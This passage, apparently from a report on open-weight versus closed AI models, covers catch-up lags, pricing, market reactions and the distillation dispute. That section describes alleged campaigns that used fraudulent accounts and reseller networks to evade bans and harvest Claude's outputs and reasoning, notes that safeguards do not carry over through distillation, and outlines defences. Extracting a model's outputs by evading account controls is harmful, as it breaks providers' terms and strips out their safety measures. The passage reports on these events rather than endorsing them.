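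A closed model pulls ahead at the start of each era, and Cloutier and colleagues timed how long open models took to match it. In mid-2023 Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In the reasoning era the gap was 12.1 points when DeepSeek R1 appeared, and DeepSeek's updated R1 closed it in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. In the agentic era Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era.

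The result depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. Opus 4.5 was the first agent that people found reliable, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and an open model took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, much less than by half. The method also measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of each era, and the closed frontier has usually moved on by then. That is why Cloutier and colleagues can find a shrinking lag while the 17 benchmarks show one that has grown since early 2025. Both show that open models were close behind after R1.

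They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though Kimi K3 beats it on their agentic average. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around Fable, but largely to benchmarks being a poor measure of real work.

Mozilla measured the lag in the length of tasks instead. It used data from METR, a research group that estimates time horizons, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, here half the time. Mozilla's fit puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also finds that the closed horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment the best closed model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

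2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

Mozilla reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, completes twelve-hour tasks half the time. An open model from the same month would complete tasks of about seven hours half the time. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's method.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of work. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and K3 came first when developers voted blind on website code. Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, which covers professional office work, so graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time at finding several pieces of information scattered through a very long text, while DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded 41% of the time. Most of these results come from the companies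 that sell the models, which can choose which benchmarks to publish, so an open model may look close to the frontier because its developer reported the tests on which it is close.

### Models that the measurements miss

All of these estimates compare released models. Epoch warns that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, or to keep competitors guessing, so its estimate of the lag may be too short. Delays between training and release are not new. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the release of Fable 5.

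If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for 114 days before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have trailed the internal frontier by 178 days rather than 64, less whatever time Moonshot held its own model. Nobody outside the companies can measure these delays before release, yet they are the part of the lag that matters most for a capability that its owner keeps secret.

Availability can also change after release. When Artificial Analysis published version 4.1 in June 2026, Fable 5 led with 60 points, but customers could not use it at the time. The best model on sale was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56. The open models therefore trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points and Fable 5 by 16.

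The same problem exists on the open side. Companies sometimes announce a model as open, publish its scores and sell access to it before anyone can download the weights. Mozilla's chart of the leading models has a separate colour for "weights promised, not shipped". Counting from the announcement gives a shorter lag than counting from the day the weights are public, as Raschka does. The announcement date may be the right one for a customer who only wants a cheaper service, but a promised model gives a government that fears losing access no more protection than a closed one until the weights can be downloaded.

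### Forecasts

If the halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe continued, the next catching-up time would be under three months. In Mozilla's fit, the time horizons of open models double every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5. If both rates held, open models would draw level in about eleven months, since they start 0.8 doublings behind and gain 0.075 doublings a month. That estimate is fragile. A small error in either doubling time would move the date by many months, and followers that improve quickly by copying known methods may not be able to keep up that pace once they reach the front.

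One forecast named 3 December 2026 as the day an open model would reach the closed frontier. On that day, however, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 31 points below Fable 5.2 and 93 days behind the first closed model to reach Kimi's level. That lag was shorter than DeepSeek R1's at its release in January 2025.

By contrast, an estimate from November 2026 has Chinese models falling as much as nine months behind, though much depends on whether their developers can get enough chips. A nine-month lag would be nothing new on private benchmarks, where open models were already eight to ten months behind in the spring, but on the Progress Index it would be triple the lag in December. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost three months further back than Kimi. If Chinese developers did fall nine months behind and Amazon's lag stayed the same, the best open model would be American.

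## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: the effect on prices, profits and market share

An open model that trails by a few months can still limit what the leaders charge, provided their customers are willing to switch to it. In the model of Windows and Linux described earlier, a free rival can take most of a monopolist's profit without displacing it. Two Chinese releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, help show how far this has happened in AI. Open models have taken over much of the routine work that software developers buy through online marketplaces. But OpenAI and Anthropic have kept growing and have not cut the prices of their best models to match.

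### Two releases at very different prices

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allowed almost any reuse. R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much.

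DeepSeek also reported training costs of only $5.6 million for the base model and $294,000 for the later stage that taught it to reason, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Outside estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's figure for the base model excluded earlier research and experiments, and other analysts have disputed DeepSeek's claims.

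Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and began selling access. Anthropic had accused the company in February of training on Claude's outputs. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, according to ZURB's *Kimi K3 Broke the Rule That Open Meant Cheap*. K3 cost as much per token as Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives Taboga's comparison of K3 with other models. Its last column shows the total cost of running each model through every test in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

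| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the full test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

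The last column matters most to a buyer, because models differ in how many tokens they use to reach an answer. K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on the test suite, against a median of 63 million for other models. Its tokens cost 40% to 50% less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the whole suite cost only 29% less. It was also the slowest model in the table, at less than half Sol's speed. R1 offered nearly the best performance at a small fraction of the price, while K3 offered it at a moderate discount. Grok 4.5, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI that scored somewhat lower, completed the suite for about a quarter of K3's cost.

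### Which companies lost value

Investors reacted to R1 a week after its release, once download figures and outside analyses had circulated. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost a record $589 billion of market value on 27 January 2025. Investors reacted to K3 immediately, ten days before anyone could download it. Taboga compared share prices over a few days around each event.

| Change in price | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
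|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | not traded | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | not traded | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | not traded | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | not traded | −35.1% |

The American market as a whole fell equally both times, but different companies took the largest losses. In January 2025 investors feared that if DeepSeek could train a leading model so cheaply, the industry would need far fewer chips. Moonshot did not claim that K3 was similarly cheap to train. Z.ai and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers of open-weight models, lost the most in July 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model until K3 appeared, and MiniMax's M3 had been the only open model that accepted both images and video. Alibaba, Tencent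 and Xiaomi also publish strong open models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares barely fell or even rose.

Taboga concludes that a company's exposure depends on what it sells besides the model. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic also buys the software around the model, fast and reliable service, and a contract with someone to hold liable. Published weights give a rival none of these. His evidence is descriptive, since both periods fell in an earnings season and the second coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The prices for OpenAI and Anthropic come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. Still, if he is right, a strong open release hurts other challengers before it hurts the leaders. This is a problem for the counterweight argument, which depends on several producers of open models staying in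 business.

The losses after R1 do not seem to have lasted. Cloutier and colleagues write that investors' bets on AI spending "quickly recovered", and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Demand for chips grew because cheaper models led people to use AI more and reasoning models consumed more tokens per task. The longer-term effect of K3 on Z.ai and MiniMax is less clear, because Taboga's comparison of share prices ends on 17 July.

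Two events are too few to establish a general pattern. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. He measured how prices moved relative to their usual trend from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, allowing for overlapping releases. The clearest result was that yields on 30-year US Treasury bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. One possible reason is that open models lead many more firms to borrow and invest in AI, although Björkegren lists several others, including different beliefs about growth.

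He found much less in share prices. Between 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When he added the 2025 releases, the difference for Google and Amazon turned slightly positive, and many of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from chance. Investors therefore seem to expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, but share prices give no reliable sign that they expect open models to reduce the leaders' profits.

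### How a free model limits a leader's price

Anyone with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, so hosts compete until the price is close to the cost of running it. In late 2025, sixteen companies were selling access to DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to many providers. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5 there.

The most that a leader can charge a customer for a task is

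p = c + (v − w) + s

Here c is the price of doing the task with the open model, v is the value of the result to the customer if the leader's model does the task, w is its value if the open model does it, and s is the cost of switching, spread over the tasks. If the leader charges more than p, the customer does better by switching to the open model.

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a company has an AI model review 1,000 contracts a month. A review is worth $10 to the company if the leader's model does it, and $9 if an open model does it, because the open model misses more. A host charges $0.50 per review. Moving to the open model would mean $6,000 of testing and rewriting instructions, or $0.50 per review over a year. The leader can then charge at most

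0.50 + (10 − 9) + 0.50 = $2.00

Without a rival, the leader could charge up to $10. If the next open model were good enough to make a review worth $9.80, that limit would fall to $1.20. The limit rises again when the leader releases a better model. A few days after K3's debut, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the Intelligence Index.

Open models can limit the prices a company pays even if it never switches to them. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson compares this to contestable markets, where a credible threat of losing customers is enough to restrain a dominant seller. He thinks if the leading companies raised prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of people would move to open models, especially for less demanding work. By the same reasoning, fewer open releases would let the leaders raise prices even on customers who had never used an open model.

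The leader may prefer to lose customers rather than cut its price, however. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 reviews are routine, with a limit of $2.00, and that the other 200 are so difficult that the open model is useless for them, so the customers would pay up to $10. Each review costs the leader $0.60 to run. If it charges everyone $2.00, it earns

1,000 × (2.00 − 0.60) = $1,400

If it charges $10 and gives up the routine work, it earns

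200 × (10.00 − 0.60) = $1,880

So the leader keeps its price at $10 even though open models have taken four-fifths of the work. The best model's list price can therefore stay high despite strong competition from open models, and the customers who benefit from that competition are those with routine work. A leader can also sell a cheaper, weaker model alongside its best one, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

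### The shares of use and of revenue

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses daily prices and token counts for models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Weighted by use, open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and scored about 90% as well on a test of doctoral-level science questions. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million on the platform and DeepSeek's earned $76,000.

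Many customers were using a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving all such customers to the better open model would cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market, the savings would have been about $25 billion in 2025. The estimate assumes that only price and benchmark scores matter, and they acknowledge that buyers may have good reasons to stay, such as the cost of switching, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models. In terms of the formula, the premium customers pay over the open price is the minimum value they place on the leader's advantage and on avoiding the trouble of switching.

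OpenRouter handled just under 1% of spending on AI models at the time. Its figures leave out chatbot subscriptions, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. Nagle and Yue argue that its customers are unusually willing to try different models, so closed models' share of spending is probably higher elsewhere. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted downloads instead of using OpenRouter's figures, which they considered skewed towards models that developers cannot easily buy anywhere else. R1 had the most downloads among models less than a year old. But people download models for many reasons, and Cloutier and colleagues claim that no one used R1 for economically valuable work.

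By the summer of 2026, open-weight models had overtaken closed models on OpenRouter. The investor Tunguz calculated in June that they had 69% of the tokens he could assign to a named open or closed model. The nearest figure for American companies alone is the share processed by Chinese models, most of which have open weights. The Japanese technology editor 一色, citing a market newsletter, reports in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％* that Chinese models processed 58% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in July, and 63% in the first week of the month. That count leaves out American open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and includes Chinese models whose weights are not public. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August on another gateway, run by the web-hosting company Vercel.

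All of these are shares of tokens, and a token share says little about money. In 2025, when closed models had 80% of the tokens and cost six times as much, they would have earned

(0.80 × 6) / (0.80 × 6 + 0.20 × 1) = 96%

of the revenue, as Nagle and Yue in fact found. If the price difference had stayed the same until June 2026, closed models would still have earned 73% of the revenue on OpenRouter with 31% of the tokens. This is only a rough estimate, since some open models, including K3, have become more expensive. Token counts also favour models that use many tokens for each answer, and they jump when developers try out a new release.

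The leaders' own sales on OpenRouter grew throughout. Taboga estimated the weekly traffic of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four companies, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

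Between January and July 2026 the four companies lost almost two-thirds of their share while nearly tripling their traffic. Most of the growth in open models was therefore additional use, or use by customers new to the marketplace. Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is nearly five times OpenRouter's traffic in July, which suggests that much use happens outside the marketplace.

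### Revenue and prices at the leading companies

OpenAI and Anthropic also grew rapidly outside the marketplaces. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of $20 billion a year in January 2026, more than triple the rate a year earlier, according to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. Anthropic's was $14 billion in early 2026. By August it had passed $65 billion, Cloutier and colleagues estimate, more than quadrupling while open models were taking over OpenRouter. Moonshot's revenue was running at $300 million a year in June, just before K3.

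A company's revenue can grow even when its prices are under pressure, because it can sell far more at a lower margin. According to press reports cited by Dubach, OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service, fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 because the cost of running its models quadrupled. OpenAI evidently did not pass all of that cost on to its customers, but competition from Anthropic and Google could explain this as well as competition from open models could.

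The evidence from list prices is mixed. When R1 appeared, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview. By November 2025 it charged $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, a much better model. Those cuts are consistent with open-weight models limiting prices, although cheaper computing and competition among closed developers would also have pushed prices down. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30, four times GPT-5's input price and three times its output price. Anthropic charged the same for Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026 as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025, so buyers of its mid-range model got a better product for the same money.

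Buyers have saved more by switching to open models than by waiting for the leading developers to cut prices. The average price of a token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23% as open models grew to more than half of its traffic. OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% after March 2026, as Chinese open models grew from a small fraction to more than half of its usage, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Developers of open models also compete with each other on price, and PYMNTS reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax both cut prices again in October.

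### Does scarce computing power hide the effect?

The simplest interpretation is that open models do not yet limit what the leaders can charge. Their customers paid six times as much in 2025, and in 2026 they accepted higher prices for the newest models while the leaders' revenue multiplied. Ben Thompson, a technology business analyst, gives a different explanation in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, which he wrote within days of K3's debut. He thinks prices are high because the leaders lack the computing power to serve everyone who wants their models.

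Thompson expects that for many tasks, one model's correct answer will soon be as good as another's. Answers would then be a commodity, like oil or copper, and the price of a commodity settles near the production cost of the most expensive supplier that buyers still need. In his example, supplier A can make ten units at $10 each, B ten at $15 and C ten at $20. Buyers want 25 units at a price of $20, so all three sell at about $20. A earns $10 on each unit, B earns $5 and C earns nothing. If A could expand enough to supply the whole market, it could charge just under $15, which neither rival could match without a loss.

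Thompson puts Anthropic and OpenAI in A's position. He believes they have some of the lowest costs per correct answer, because their models use fewer tokens and run at great scale, but that they lack the chips to expand. Their high prices create what he calls a "price umbrella", under which open models look cheap even if they cost just as much to run. He expects the leaders to cut prices when the chip shortage ends. In his account, scarcity does hide a coming fall in prices, but the leaders benefit from that fall because they can undercut the hosts of open models.

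There is good evidence that computing power is in short supply. Thompson reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was already short of it for its existing models. In July, Moonshot paused new subscriptions to K3 within days because it could not serve the demand. Publishing the weights helps a developer in that position because other companies can serve the customers it has to turn away. In the contract example, a leader that can handle only 200 reviews a month will sell them to the customers who pay $10, and has no reason to cut its price to win the rest.

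The shortage explains why the leaders do not cut prices, but not why customers pay those prices. On OpenRouter in 2025, buyers could get the cheaper open models immediately but mostly chose not to. Thompson accepts that buyers want Anthropic and OpenAI specifically, which means answers are not yet a commodity. His claim about costs is also hard to reconcile with the hosts' prices. Independent hosts had to cover their own costs, yet they sold open models for a sixth of the price of closed ones. OpenAI, with a gross margin of 33%, could not have cut its average price that far without losing money, unless much of its cost came from free users.

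Open models may also raise the leaders' costs. Thompson points out in an earlier Stratechery essay, *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, that a good open model makes chips more useful to everyone who owns or rents them. Anthropic then has to compete for computing power with companies that could use it to run an open model, so it pays more for capacity and its profits fall even if its own prices don't change.

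Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* predicts that the market will divide, with a few closed companies selling the most capable models and many open ones competing at commodity prices for narrower tasks. This prediction fits the evidence from 2026 better than either of the other two interpretations. Buyers saved money by moving routine work to open models, while the leading companies kept their high prices for work that open models did less well. For that work, the main limit on the price of Claude Fable 5 was competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, another closed model, which cost about 40% less to run through the same tests.

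## The distillation dispute: Anthropic, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot

American companies say that several makers of open-weight models stay close to the frontier by training on the answers of competing closed models. If so, the developers who are supposed to check the leaders depend on those leaders for part of their progress. Anthropic has published a fairly detailed case that Chinese developers collected Claude's answers on a very large scale. Much less is known about how much those answers improved the developers' own models.

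### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to transfer what a large, slow model (the teacher) had learned to a small model (the student) that takes less computation to run. An image-recognition model gives every possible label a probability, and the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative too. In their example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, and far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student that sees only the label "BMW" doesn't learn about that difference.

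The probabilities of wrong labels are often too small to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues soften them. The teacher calculates a raw score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%, so the student can learn from all three.

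Training adjusts the student to make a number called the loss as small as possible. *KDExplainer* (2021), a later paper on the method, writes the loss as

L = α·C + (1 − α)·D

C is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. D measures how far the student's softened probabilities s are from the teacher's, t. It equals Σ t_i log(t_i/s_i), which is zero when the two match. The weight α sets the balance between matching the correct labels and matching the teacher, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results when the correct labels counted for much less.

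"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, the student, made 146 when trained in the ordinary way. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another test, the student's training images included no 3s. After one setting was corrected, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

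### Learning from text alone

A customer of Claude or ChatGPT normally gets words without the full set of probabilities behind them. The customer can still save the answers and fine-tune a student to reproduce them. If an answer consists of N tokens, w_1 to w_N, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ_n log s(w_n)

Here s(w_n) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's nth token, given the question and the preceding tokens. The student learns from the tokens the teacher wrote, without seeing the probabilities of the alternatives. Collecting more answers recovers some of that information. If the teacher begins an answer with one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, thousands of answers will show those proportions, but a word with a one-in-a-million chance will appear only about once in a million answers.

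Closed developers hide their models' reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers, because the traces are better training material than final answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that they can contain information the final answer leaves out.

A teacher can also write exercises and mark the student's attempts. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour earns the student high marks. In principle, the student can surpass the teacher this way, for instance when the exercise is to write a program and an automatic test decides whether it works. Imitation alone doesn't train the student to surpass the teacher, because the loss is lowest when the student reproduces the teacher, mistakes included.

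None of these methods supplies a base model. The student model must already have enough capacity and training to learn from the teacher, and someone has to pay for that. The teacher's safeguards do not reliably transfer, partly because some are separate filters around the model. Not all of its habits transfer either. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek's V4 Flash and found that the new model answered a question about Uyghur detention camps to which DeepSeek's model had responded with a denial.

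However, Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even from exchanges that contain little about those subjects, because it learns the teacher's general reasoning.

### What the American companies allege

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly obtained OpenAI's data. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to disguise their access to its models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*.

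Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used resellers who run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

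DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind them, and asked for politically safe replies to questions that Chinese censors would object to. Moonshot concentrated on coding, data analysis and the use of software tools. MiniMax collected mostly examples of coding agents at work. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

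In September Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, several of them much larger.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
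| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests over ten days. Some contained confidential data, including surveillance footage that a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded to what he thought was Kimi.

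A rough calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose each exchange used 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, at the $5 and $25 per million that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 4.8. One exchange would cost

5,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.075

The 16 million exchanges in the February report would then cost $1.2 million, and Alibaba's 151 million about $11 million. Coding agents send long histories back to the model at every step, so the actual costs could have been several times higher. They would still be much less than the $170 million that outsiders estimate for training Llama 3.1 405B.

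### The White House and Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had developed the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which let it switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. Kratsios also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same day.

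Moonshot did not immediately respond to the US accusation. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded", and a foreign ministry spokesman objected to the politicisation of technology, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which Anthropic accused in February, had not replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, although Moonshot has at some point denied developing its models through distillation.

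Chinese officials took a different line in private. According to an American official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

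Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it, Stan (2026) reported in *White House* for the technology site The Next Web. Two days after Kratsios's accusation, Huang defended open models in his first post on X. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs such models. Anthropic and OpenAI, which pressed for restrictions, were both preparing to sell shares to the public. In The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a former Commerce Department official called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and said it was mostly about money.

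Mark Zuckerberg has also defended distillation as an important principle of the open-source ecosystem. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and the leading companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The complaint is about using false accounts and breaking contracts such as OpenAI's, which generally forbids customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

### How good the evidence is

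The best-supported allegation is that people working for these companies queried Claude on a very large scale. Anthropic says it matched network addresses, payment methods and request data, traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and in some cases had confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. But outsiders cannot verify this because no one has published the necessary server logs, account records or training data, as IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out.

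The claim about Fable and K3 has less support. Kratsios wrote "we have information" but did not publish it. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that a US government investigation in September repeated the charge and added that Moonshot had used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2. But in its own report that month, Anthropic described the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models. Most of the requests that Moonshot relayed went to Opus, and the only attempt on Fable that Anthropic described was by Zhipu, which gave it up.

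The timing also complicates the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to train K3. A pseudonymous commentator claimed on X that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, before Fable 5 had been available for long enough to distil. Nobody has verified that, but the US government had Fable withdrawn about a month before K3 appeared, which left Moonshot little time. Moonshot would not have needed much, however, since a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on new data, and Zhipu processed over 770,000 exchanges in ten days.

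In August, academic researchers reported that K3, given the opening words of a closed model's hidden reasoning, sometimes continued in ways strikingly similar to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude Opus, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation for K3. But K3 most closely matched Opus and Sol, so the study does not support the specific charge about Fable.

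### How much distillation shortens the lag

Nobody has published an experiment that trains a model near the frontier twice, once with a competitor's outputs and once without them. The closest evidence is from smaller models. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that fewer than a million samples from a stronger model could drastically improve a weaker one, as Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* reported at the time. A model far behind the stronger one has the most to learn, so the result is weak evidence for how much a model only months behind would gain. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, but does not quantify them. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the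 developers' gains "substantial" but conceded that the company could not quantify them precisely.

Klein thinks distillation matters most for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models gain much of their skill as agents. That fits the requests, which mainly targeted coding and tool use.

The US State Department told its diplomats in April that distilled models appear comparable on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". Open models do trail closed ones by more on secret tests than on public ones. Partial copying could explain this, but so could developers training their models for the public tests. After reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, Reuters also concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

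The companies' estimates are hard to separate from their interests. In February Anthropic argued that rapid Chinese progress had wrongly convinced people that American limits on chip exports do not work, when much of that progress came from American models. The case for the limits would be weaker if Chinese developers had made that progress mostly by themselves. Just Security agrees with Anthropic that engineering alone does not explain China's efficiency, but its evidence consists largely of the same disclosures by American companies. The September investigation called DeepSeek's claim of very cheap training false because the company had used distilled data for R1. DeepSeek's published figure would omit the cost of developing the teacher model, but so would the figure for any model trained by distillation.

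Distillation sets a minimum lag, because a follower must wait until it can query a model, then collect the answers, train on them and test the result. The Information, a technology news site, reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. Astra went on sale in early September, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about seven weeks later. If the report is right, a follower can make use of a new model's outputs within a few weeks.

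### The defences and their effect

Closed developers defend against distillation in three main ways. They show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. They check accounts, using methods such as asking customers they suspect to prove their identity and tracing groups of accounts to one organisation. They also run classifiers, small models that recognise and block attempts to extract reasoning.

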